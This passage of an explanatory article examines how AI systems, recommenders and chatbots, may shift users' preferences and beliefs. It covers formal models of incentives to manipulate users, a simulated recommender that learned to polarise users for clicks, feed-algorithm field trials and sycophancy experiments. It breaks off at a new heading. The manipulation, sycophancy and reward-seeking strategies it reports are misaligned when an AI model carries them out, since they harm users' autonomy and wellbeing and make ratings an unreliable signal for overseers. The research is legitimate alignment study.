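If each step is judged by what Bob wants at that step, turning him into a conspiracy theorist benefits the system from the third step on. If every step is judged by what he wants at the end, it benefits the system immediately, since only the opinion of the Bob it has produced counts. Carroll and colleagues think sycophancy and deception in language models may partly take this form. The rater judges an answer after reading it, so flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission can raise the rating of that same answer.

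The size of the first cost matters less than one might expect. Suppose the system earns *g* per step from the unchanged person and *G* per step from the changed one, and that the step in which it changes her costs *C*. Changing her pays when

−*C* + (*H* − 1)*G* > *Hg*, or *H* > (*C* + *G*) / (*G* − *g*)

For Bob that is 200/90, or about 2.2 steps. If the conspiracy theorist scored each exposure at only 11, just above the 10 that natural Bob gives for being left alone, the change would still raise the total reward after 111 steps, because the system loses reward only once and gains a little at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems where there are two possible sets of wants, nothing happens by chance, and the change can't be reversed. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it could ever earn without it, the change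 is optimal over a long enough horizon.

Adding up the scores assumes that a 100 from natural Bob is worth the same as a 100 from Bob the conspiracy theorist. A defender of this objective could argue that, if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, because he hates the first exposure and enjoys it from then on. But in practice the scores would come from feedback that each Bob gives in his own frame of mind. If natural Bob learned that the system adds them up, he could protect himself by rating the first exposure at −10,000. The conspiracy theorist could exaggerate in the same way, and neither would have a reason to stop.

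Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the system changes a person even though both her original and changed selves object. Her original self rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Her changed self rates them 25 and 20, so both selves prefer being left alone by the same margin. Over ten steps, a system that leaves her alone collects 50 points. One that influences her for nine steps and then stops collects 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the changed self gives higher marks for everything. Someone who is sure that the marks measure well-being on a single scale could still accept that outcome. Carroll and colleagues would instead respect the preference both selves share, which seems safer when nobody knows how to check whether they use the same scale.

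### Locking in the starting point

Scoring the system by Bob's initial wants seems like the obvious fix. It protects natural Bob at every horizon, and because his later wants don't count toward the score, the system can't raise its score by making them easier to satisfy.

A problem arises if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. Showing him conspiracies then earns 100 per step for as long as the system runs. If a friend talks him out of his beliefs in the second month, he will hate the material and would score each new exposure at −100. The system will still count it as +100, so its best policy is to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Refitting the reward model every few months may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist until the next round of questions, he will again say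 he wants conspiracies.

A more realistic example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. The developer learns what Charlie wants at the start, when he approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought, and trains the chatbot to score well by those initial preferences over long conversations. The chatbot will tend to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. In the Overcooked kitchen, a robot that acts on a person's initial preference for plates would stop her from putting even one onion in a pot, in case she came to enjoy it.

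### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which they call notions of alignment, and work out what an optimal system would do under each in a few small examples.

| Whose wants the system optimises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each step | It pays to move people to wants that earn more |
| Her final wants | It pays, even within one step, to produce a final self who approves |
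| Her initial wants | The system locks them in, or changes them as a by-product of fulfilling them |
| The wants she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on that course, and may still change her as a by-product |
| Her wants at each step, but the system must leave their natural development unchanged | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Her present wants, looking one step ahead | Clickbait pays, since its costs come later, and the system is less capable |
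| One set of wants that the designer has picked as correct | Someone has to pick, and fulfilling those wants can still change her |
| All the selves she could become, each of whom must find the system at least as good as its absence | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The last rule, ParetoUD, is meant to permit influence only when it is plainly welcome. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that the system couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another. The rule works in some cases. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the system can talk Taylor into either career. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is best, but both agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either choice.

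Such agreement is rare, and the rule makes it rarer by requiring it from every version of the person that the system *could* produce. For example, if a tutor could turn a pupil into someone who despises learning, the tutor would need the consent of that hypothetical version of her before teaching her anything.

Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their evidence consists of counterexamples, which show that an objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. An objective that mishandles Bob might work well in a maths tutor. They also decided which outcomes counted as undesirable, and say that readers may disagree. They did not rule out that some other objective would succeed. They considered minimising the worst regret of any self, but expected that to fail too, and they looked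 briefly at standard rules for combining different people's interests without finding an improvement. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of whose wants come first.

### The poet and the personal trainer

Bob's case seems to suggest that the earlier self should have the final say. Carroll and colleagues test this idea with a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the story, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he does become a poet, he will dislike the life.

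A system that optimises for Derek's initial wants will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though once he is a poet he scores every further step at −10. The gain comes from the poetry, and the change in his wants is a by-product. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an incentive for influence, because by their definition an objective creates one whenever every optimal policy makes the person's wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. A system that optimises for the wants Derek has at each step will leave him alone, and his greatest ambition will go unfulfilled.

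Nobody has deceived Derek, and neither of his selves is obviously confused. Which system serves him better depends on whether fulfilling an ambition is worth anything to a person who no longer enjoys the result, and philosophers disagree about that. Someone has to answer this question, by choosing which scores to add, before the formalism can be used to calculate the best policy.

In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, she gives 10 for being left alone and −100 for a nudge. If the trainer nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic, and then she gives 100 for nudges and −100 for being left alone. Apart from the names, this case is identical to Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, but no objective that depends only on the numbers can do both.

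Carroll and colleagues argue that an engineer can't avoid the problem by treating the person's wants as another fact about the world and writing a single reward function that takes them as an input. Somebody still has to decide how that function scores an exposure that natural Bob hates and the conspiracy theorist will love.

Another suggestion is that each person has one true set of preferences beneath the changing ones, which she would express if she were fully informed, calm and impartial. But nobody can meet those conditions, and recovering the true preferences from ordinary feedback would require an accurate model of every human bias. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a set exists.

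As a compromise, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2019) proposes that a decision-maker take a weighted average of the judgements of her different selves. In Bob's case, always showing conspiracies beats never showing them if natural Bob has less than about 65% of the weight. The same threshold holds for Diana's tired self. A designer could get the intuitive answer in both cases by giving natural Bob 80% and tired Diana 40%, but would already have to know which self deserved more trust. Carroll and colleagues regard the proposal as progress, but note that reasonable weights could still produce inconsistent plans if the decision-maker sets them anew at each step.

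The dispute over authority is practical as well as philosophical. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it respects her considered decision but overrules what she, an adult, wants now. If it complies, her earlier request served no purpose. And if its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may have spent the time in between easing her worries about her health, in which case it partly caused the second request.

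### Education, therapy and manipulation

People are often glad that their preferences changed. A teenager who finds opera dull may be grateful ten years later to the teacher who made her sit through it. Therapy often aims to change what a patient wants, and a good course changes at least some pupils' interests. Carroll and colleagues accept this and note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. A model that counts every preference shift as harm would rule out these products.

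The simplest way to make room for them is to ask the person afterwards. Carroll and colleagues cite L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019), who hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge after it. What happened to Bob, the conspiracy theorist, easily passes that test. Pettigrew (2022) therefore asks that the person agree both before and after the nudge. This rules out what happened to Bob, but it also seems to rule out nudging Diana, who objects while she is on the couch.

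Diana presumably signed up for a personal trainer on another day, knowing that she would sometimes resent it. The model can't record this directly. Its reward functions score events, so they can reflect a wish about how one's wants should change only through the scores they give to the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the reward function to cover moves from one set of wants to another, so that people can evaluate the change itself. Diana could then endorse becoming energetic even while she dislikes being nudged, and natural Bob could reject becoming a conspiracy theorist however much he would enjoy it later.

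A system might change these second-order wants too. Carroll and colleagues cite an argument by George (2001) that second-order wants change less often than ordinary ones, and that they remain a usable standard as long as the two don't change together. That condition is plausible when a system changes someone's taste in food, but less so when it talks with her every day about who she wants to be.

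The model also leaves out how an action changes a person, since *T* gives only the probability that it does. Suppose one trainer explains to Diana why exercise would help, and another makes her ashamed of her body. If both get her off the couch and she gives both nudges the same score, they are identical in the model. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws the usual distinction between persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, and manipulation, which often works covertly or through emotional and cognitive weaknesses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many ethicists consider manipulation harmful in itself, because people under its influence aren't in control of their own behaviour. On that view, the wrong done to Bob lies in how the system changed him, and no number of later 100s can make up for it.

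Separating beliefs from wants would help in some cases. The cognitive state *θ* combines the two, and what changes in Bob is largely his beliefs. If his enjoyment depends on thinking the theories are true, a designer could score the system by how Bob would rate the material if he knew the facts, as Carroll and colleagues propose for deception generally. His ratings of 100 would probably disappear, while Diana's would stay. But a system that used only true stories to give Bob a lasting taste for outrage would still score well.

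Another approach is to limit how far and how fast a system may change what people want, whatever the direction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls this *bounded influence*. It measures the distance between what a person is expected to want with the system and what she would be expected to want under some baseline, then caps both the total over the time horizon and the amount per step. The baseline need not be the system's absence. In education it could be a human tutor, so a program that interests a child in geometry as much as a good tutor would counts as hardly influencing her. This fits the intuitions about Bob and Diana if Diana's baseline is a human trainer and Bob's is a feed without conspiracy theories. The moral judgment then depends on the choice of baseline, because the two changes are the same size if the baseline in both cases is doing nothing.

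The developer's interests are also involved. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for personalised systems, warns that they might gradually shift users in commercially or politically valuable directions, and calls this "preference laundering". Afterwards, the system appears to be giving users exactly what they want. The DR-MDP does not represent the developer's interests, so it could assign the same payoffs to a tutor who makes a pupil love reading and a shop assistant who makes her love a brand.

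The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers disagree on how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, so no list of additions is likely to satisfy everyone. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question the more basic assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. Diana's case gives them some support. The nudge is probably acceptable because she values her health whether or not she feels like moving, which her scores on the couch and in the gym don't capture.

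## Do recommender systems shift their users' preferences?

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos and products people see online. They deal with the same person for years, and companies usually score them on *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes and time spent, so they are an obvious place to look for the preference shifts that the mathematics predicts. The claim that recommenders shift preferences can mean that a recommender could learn to do so, that feeds do change the people who read them, or that a deployed recommender has learned to change people because doing so raises its score. Simulations can test the first claim and field experiments can test the second, but companies hold most of the evidence needed to test the third.

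### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses the term *user tampering* for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions through its suggestions to get more engagement later. The paper defines the term with a causal influence diagram, which draws an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects and marks the system's decisions and rewards.

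A recommender typically works from a record of its recent suggestions and the user's clicks. Two users with identical records can still differ. Suppose two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. An article on national politics will probably do better with her. The diagram therefore needs a variable for interests that the system can't observe, and because reading can change a person's interests, it contains this path:

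recommendation → user's later interests → later clicks → later reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if the recommender has an incentive to tamper, meaning that it can affect a user's interests and some such effect would raise its expected reward. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it has learned to recommend something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone's interests.

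User tampering changes users' preferences but leaves the recorded reward accurate. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most proposed fixes for reward tampering therefore don't work against it. Several of those fixes require that whatever is being protected, in this case the user's preferences, has no influence on what the system observes. But a recommender that couldn't observe users' reactions would have nothing to learn from. Rewarding the system according to a model of the user's initial interests would avoid this problem but would cause reward lock-in.

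To test whether a standard algorithm would exploit tampering, they used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. The recommender showed each of five simulated users 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. The "strong left" user, for example, initially had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Whenever the recommender showed a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposite side, the simulation multiplied that user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side by a random factor that averaged more than 1, capping the chance at 75%.

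The recommender learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed them centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they had by then come to like more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, who could not be polarised in the simulation, articles that user liked. The strategy also worked on four users who were not included in training.

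Whether this strategy increases clicks depends on how strongly users react. Suppose the recommender already knows that the user is strong left. Showing her only left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing article raised her click rate on left-wing articles by 10%, seven of them would raise it to the maximum, and the session would get 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 ≈ 18 clicks. But if each one raised that rate by only 2%, the first would lose 0.3 clicks and add only about 0.23 over the rest of the session. Showing any number of right-wing articles would then reduce total clicks.

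Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards. They consider this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy although a safer one was nearly as good. The similar rewards also mean that tampering gained the recommender little, even in an environment built to allow it. The alternative's random phase still polarised users a little by accident.

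### Estimating a shift before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company could predict a new recommender's effect on its users' preferences before launching it. The method starts with logs of what existing recommenders offered people and what those people chose. A neural network learns from these logs to predict each user's next choice. It first estimates the user's current preferences, then applies a rule, supplied by the researchers, that links preferences to choices. The company can then use the network to simulate users' choices under the new recommender, one at a time, and track how their predicted preferences change.

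To decide which movements are worrying, Carroll and colleagues avoid defining a bad shift. They list some *safe shifts*, changes they trust not to be very harmful, and measure how far a recommender takes people away from them. One reference point is the user's initial preferences. The other is her "natural" preferences, meaning those she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. For each reference point, the measure is

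distance = sum over steps of [engagement(item, actual preferences) − engagement(item, reference preferences)]

where the item is whatever the user chose at that step. The distance is large if she now enjoys things that she would not have enjoyed with the reference preferences.

Suppose a user who used to watch gardening videos now watches angry political clips. A clip scores 0.9 for engagement under her present preferences, −0.2 under her initial ones and 0.1 under her natural ones, so the distances from the present score for that step are 1.1 and 0.8. Carroll and colleagues credit a recommender with the sum of the three scores, which is 0.8 for the clip. A gardening video that scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, in the same order, gets 2.3, even though she would now find it less engaging than the clip.

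They compared a recommender trained on a long horizon, one that looks only at the next choice, and a long-horizon one trained on the three-part score. These are their totals when they had full access to the simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement with present preferences | With initial preferences | With natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
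| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scores 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which scores 40% worse than the penalised one. But the long-horizon recommender gets much more engagement than either. It does this by shifting users' preferences so far that, on average, they would originally have been indifferent to what they ended up choosing.

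The penalised recommender was trained on the same three-part score that was then used to rank it, so its lead shows that the training worked but doesn't measure how much better off users are. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. That is fair when the comparison is with the short-horizon recommender (a loss of about 8%), but the penalised system gets about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon one, which a company would notice. The penalty also applies to every unlisted change in preferences, including welcome ones.

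The short-horizon recommender also shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though by less. It showed users whatever would engage them most at that moment, and what they saw still changed their preferences. Shortening the horizon therefore removes the incentive to shift preferences without preventing the shift.

Carroll and colleagues then repeated the exercise using only the learned model of users, which is all a company would have. The ranking stayed the same, but the worst recommender, a long-horizon system trained on the learned model, got an estimated score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. A company that relied on its own estimates would have correctly identified the problem system but underestimated how bad it was.

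### How much depends on the simulated user

In both simulations, the researchers chose how users' preferences change. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users expect future feeds to resemble the present one, and they drift towards preferences that would make those feeds enjoyable. The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle. In two regions of the circle, users choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. This effect is weaker in one region than in the other. Users start near the weaker region and drift towards it if the feed is random, but the long-horizon recommender moves them to the stronger one. The simulation therefore includes Russell's argument about predictable users as an assumption. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that this may not happen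 in real settings.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume something different, called biased assimilation. People move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. If *p* is the user's preferences and *q* the item, both written as vectors of length 1, then after each recommendation

new *p* ∝ *p* + *η*(*p* · *q*)*q*

where *p* · *q* is how much she likes the item, from −1 to 1, and *η* sets how impressionable she is. Suppose *η* is 0.1 and she only mildly likes an item, at 0.2. If the recommender shows her nothing else, her liking rises to about 0.47 after ten recommendations, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30.

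With users like this, getting high ratings is almost trivial, because the recommender only has to find something the user slightly likes and keep showing it. This changes the user's preferences even if the recommender does no planning and has no representation of the possibility of changing them. The result is a *feedback loop*, in which the recommender treats a click as a sign of taste and shows more of the same, and the exposure strengthens the taste. Dean and Morgenstern also show that a recommender can break the loop if it knows the user's initial preferences and the available content is varied enough. It can then mix items so that their effects roughly cancel out and the user's preferences stay about the same.

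A feedback loop can also narrow a user's clicks without any change in the user. A recommender learns only from reactions to what it has shown, so if it stops offering someone cookery videos, she stops clicking on them and appears to have lost interest. Narrowing clicks are therefore weak evidence of narrowing preferences. Boredom counteracts this loop, because people tire of highly similar items and engage less with a recommender that keeps showing them.

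The three models differ even on what happens when a feed keeps showing people things they dislike. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users slowly come to like them. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, users dislike them more. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, partisans become keener on their own side, and centrists don't react. A strategy that works on one kind of user would fail on another. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary learning algorithms can find a way to increase their reward by changing users, if one exists and the increase is large enough. They can't show whether one exists for real people.

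### Changing real feeds

Academics worked with Meta to run the largest early trials on its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election campaign. In the best-known trial, published in 2023, Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the latest posts first. This substantially changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Related trials that varied how much people saw from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

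Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off may not undo the effects of switching it on. They tested both directions in the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned active US users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before it began and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

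| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. About 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

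Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds, which contain only posts from accounts they follow, had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched. A long-time user who turns the algorithm off stops seeing its suggestions but still follows these accounts, so her feed may still reflect what the algorithm once showed her.

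This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because people had chosen their original feed themselves, and those who had opted out of the algorithm may react to it differently from those who never did. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

The choice of whom to follow is also the trial's closest measure of a preference shift that matters for a recommender's reward, because following an account changes what a person clicks on. Views on Ukraine are largely beliefs, and a change in them needn't affect clicks. Some people may have wanted such accounts all along, though, and only discovered through the algorithm that they existed.

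A second experiment on X changed only how much hostile or antidemocratic political content people saw in their algorithmic feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gave 1,256 US users a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they read. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The trial lasted ten days during the 2024 campaign, and the extension changed feeds only on the last seven.

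Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. Anger and sadness also changed by several points while people were reading, but emotions did not differ significantly in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

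Feeds can therefore change how people feel about their opponents, although X's own algorithm had no measurable effect on those feelings in Gauthier and colleagues' trial. These results are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues deliberately changed one influential part of the feed, while switching on X's whole algorithm changes many things at once, including how much entertainment people see.

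Piccardi and colleagues also note that in large trials, showing people more content from the other party has sometimes reduced polarisation and sometimes increased it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender's strategy relied on such content always making partisans more partisan. If real users sometimes react the other way, a recommender that tried this strategy would often lose clicks.

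### What a short trial can miss

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers on the seven-week X trial, calls the effects small by the usual conventions but notes that people have used such feeds for years (PsyPost, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*). The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may change quickly, while political identities could take far longer to change than a trial of several weeks allows.

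A trial can easily miss a slow change. Suppose a feed would eventually shift some attitude by 0.3 standard deviations, and that half the shift takes a year. After seven weeks, 1 − 0.5^(7/52), or about 9%, of the shift would have happened, which is 0.027 standard deviations. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, they measured an overall shift in attitudes of 0.12, with a margin of error of about 0.08 in either direction, so an effect of 0.027 would have been too small to detect. By the same calculation, if people left an algorithm after years of using it, seven weeks would undo only a small part of its effect.

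It would be just as wrong to assume that a seven-week effect keeps growing at the same rate for a decade. People may react to a new feed at once and then stop changing, or drift back when the news changes. In the reranking trial, the anger had faded by the final survey.

Trials that randomise individuals also miss any change that reaches everyone. If an algorithm rewards outrage and writers respond by producing more of it, people with chronological feeds will see the angrier posts too, so comparing them with people on the algorithmic feed won't reveal the effect. Experiments that take people off a platform avoid part of this problem. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. A similar study during the 2020 election found a fall in self-reported support for Trump, but it did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

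### Has a deployed system learned to change people because it pays?

None of this research shows that a deployed recommender has learned to shift preferences to increase later engagement. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The later trials on X measured influence but were not designed to find out why the algorithm promotes what it does.

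Carroll and colleagues describe long-horizon training as a growing trend and cite work by YouTube and Meta that improved the performance of real products. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook has begun to use reinforcement learning in its systems. These training methods make it possible for a recommender to learn user tampering, but their use doesn't show that one has.

X's algorithm raised engagement and moved users' opinions to the right in the same trial, but the trial can't show whether the change in opinion made people click more. A simpler explanation is that the algorithm showed them livelier posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes as those in the chronological one. An algorithm that picks popular posts could shift people's politics as a by-product, even if the shift did nothing to raise engagement.

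The reranking trial is weak evidence against a strong incentive, at least for hostile posts. Showing people more or fewer hostile posts did not significantly change how often they visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they reposted and liked things. Hostile posts also got no more engagement than other political posts, though political posts as a group got more than non-political ones. The differences in reposts and likes were in the direction expected if hostile posts increase engagement, and a larger trial might detect them. A week is also too short to test whether changed users become more profitable later, and neither trial measured whether people with more extreme views are easier to predict, which Russell's argument depends on.

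An owner or engineer could also bias a feed deliberately. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to make them manipulate political opinions, but cautioned that this doesn't show that anyone is doing so now. An outside observer might not be able to tell whether a feed was biased deliberately, as a by-product of maximizing clicks, or through a learned strategy for changing users, because all three could produce the same feed.

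Companies could tell these apart much better than outsiders can. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues note that only platforms have the power to study the effects of feed ranking. The researchers got around this with a browser extension, and Gauthier and colleagues used a setting that X happened to offer. Neither method reveals what a recommender's training rewards or how far into the future it counts those rewards, but the company knows both. If the training counts only short-term rewards, that would be strong evidence against the recommender having learned to change people for later gain.

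A company could also randomly assign users to a recommender with a long horizon or one with a short horizon, and keep them on it for a year or more. It could then give both groups the same varied feed for a few days. Because the feeds would be identical, differences in what the groups clicked on would reflect differences in the people. The company could also check its logs to see whether the users who changed were the more engaged ones.

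The most direct test would follow Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting tampering. A company could use its logs to build a model of its users, then train one recommender on simulated users whose preferences respond to the feed and another on simulated users whose preferences stay fixed. It could then look for situations in which the two recommend different items. A recommender would appear to be exploiting tampering if it showed someone items she dislikes, losing clicks at first, and recovered those clicks later, after her tastes had changed.

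Even that would need interpretation, because a recommender may also give up clicks to learn what a user likes, as the simulated one did in its opening phase. The definition also counts any difference between the two recommenders, so it would count a music service as exploiting tampering if it introduced a listener to jazz because she would probably come to love it. Errors in the user model also affect the test. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, such errors made the worst recommender look about twice as good as it was.

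## Do chatbots change what users believe and want?

Chatbots are easier to experiment on than recommender systems because a few lines of instructions can make the same model agree with users, argue with them or stay neutral. Researchers can randomly assign each person to a version, measure how their views change, and ask them to rate the chatbot.

If the chatbot version that changes people most also earns the best ratings, training on ratings will favour it. As with recommender systems, though, the change could be a by-product of whatever earns those ratings.

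### Telling people they were right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and then reported three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. The comparison used 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with an answer from a professional columnist or a popular reply on Reddit. A language model labelled whether each answer endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do.

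Press accounts differ on whether the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did or 49 percentage points more often. The article uses the phrase "49% more often", but its figures are percentage points. The human advisers endorsed the user 39% of the time, so a rate 49% higher would be 58%. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, lists a rate for each model. They run from 77% to 94% and average 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. (The article gives 48 in its results and 49 in its summary.)

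These rates cover only the answers that clearly took a side. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of answers didn't, and neither did 69% of the human ones. Across all answers, the preprint's figures imply that the average model openly endorsed the user about 25% of the time and openly criticised them about 3% of the time, compared with 12% and 19% for the human advisers. The gap therefore comes at least as much from the models criticising less often as from their endorsing more often. Popular replies on Reddit may also be harsher than a friend's.

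Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On a third set, statements describing potentially harmful or dishonest acts, the average endorsement rate was 47%, but individual models ranged from 22% to 71%. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, so most of the models are now old.

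In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written one of four such Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the author's behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own past with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. Everyone then answered questions on a seven-point scale. The table shows how the answers of people who received agreement differed from those of people who received criticism.

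| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. A warm, chatty tone did not change these effects. People trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

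Participants also rated the agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality and expressed more trust in the model. In the live chat, they rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions. They didn't seem to notice the bias, since similar shares spontaneously described the agreeing chatbot (7%) and the critical one (8%) as objective or unbiased.

All of these results compare agreement with outright disapproval, with no neutral group, so we can't tell how much agreement raised people's conviction and how much criticism lowered it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, using a second model call to strip validating language from its replies. People who talked with an agreeing chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who talked with a challenging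 one, but not significantly more certain than those who talked with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one.

This is what we would expect if much of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the criticism. It isn't conclusive, because the two teams asked different questions, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet agreement. Rathje and colleagues (2025) also reported that short conversations with an agreeable chatbot left people with more extreme and confident opinions.

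It is also unclear whether the extra conviction was a mistake. In the imagined conflicts, it moved people away from the Reddit community's verdict. But for the live chat, Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose disputes in which either side could have a case, so some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves.

Conviction and approval rose together in all three experiments, which is enough to give a system trained on ratings an incentive to agree with users. Showing an incentive to *change* users would require comparing people who heard the same agreement, to see whether those who changed their minds more gave higher ratings than those who didn't change their minds. Cheng and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

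### Confirming examples and random ones

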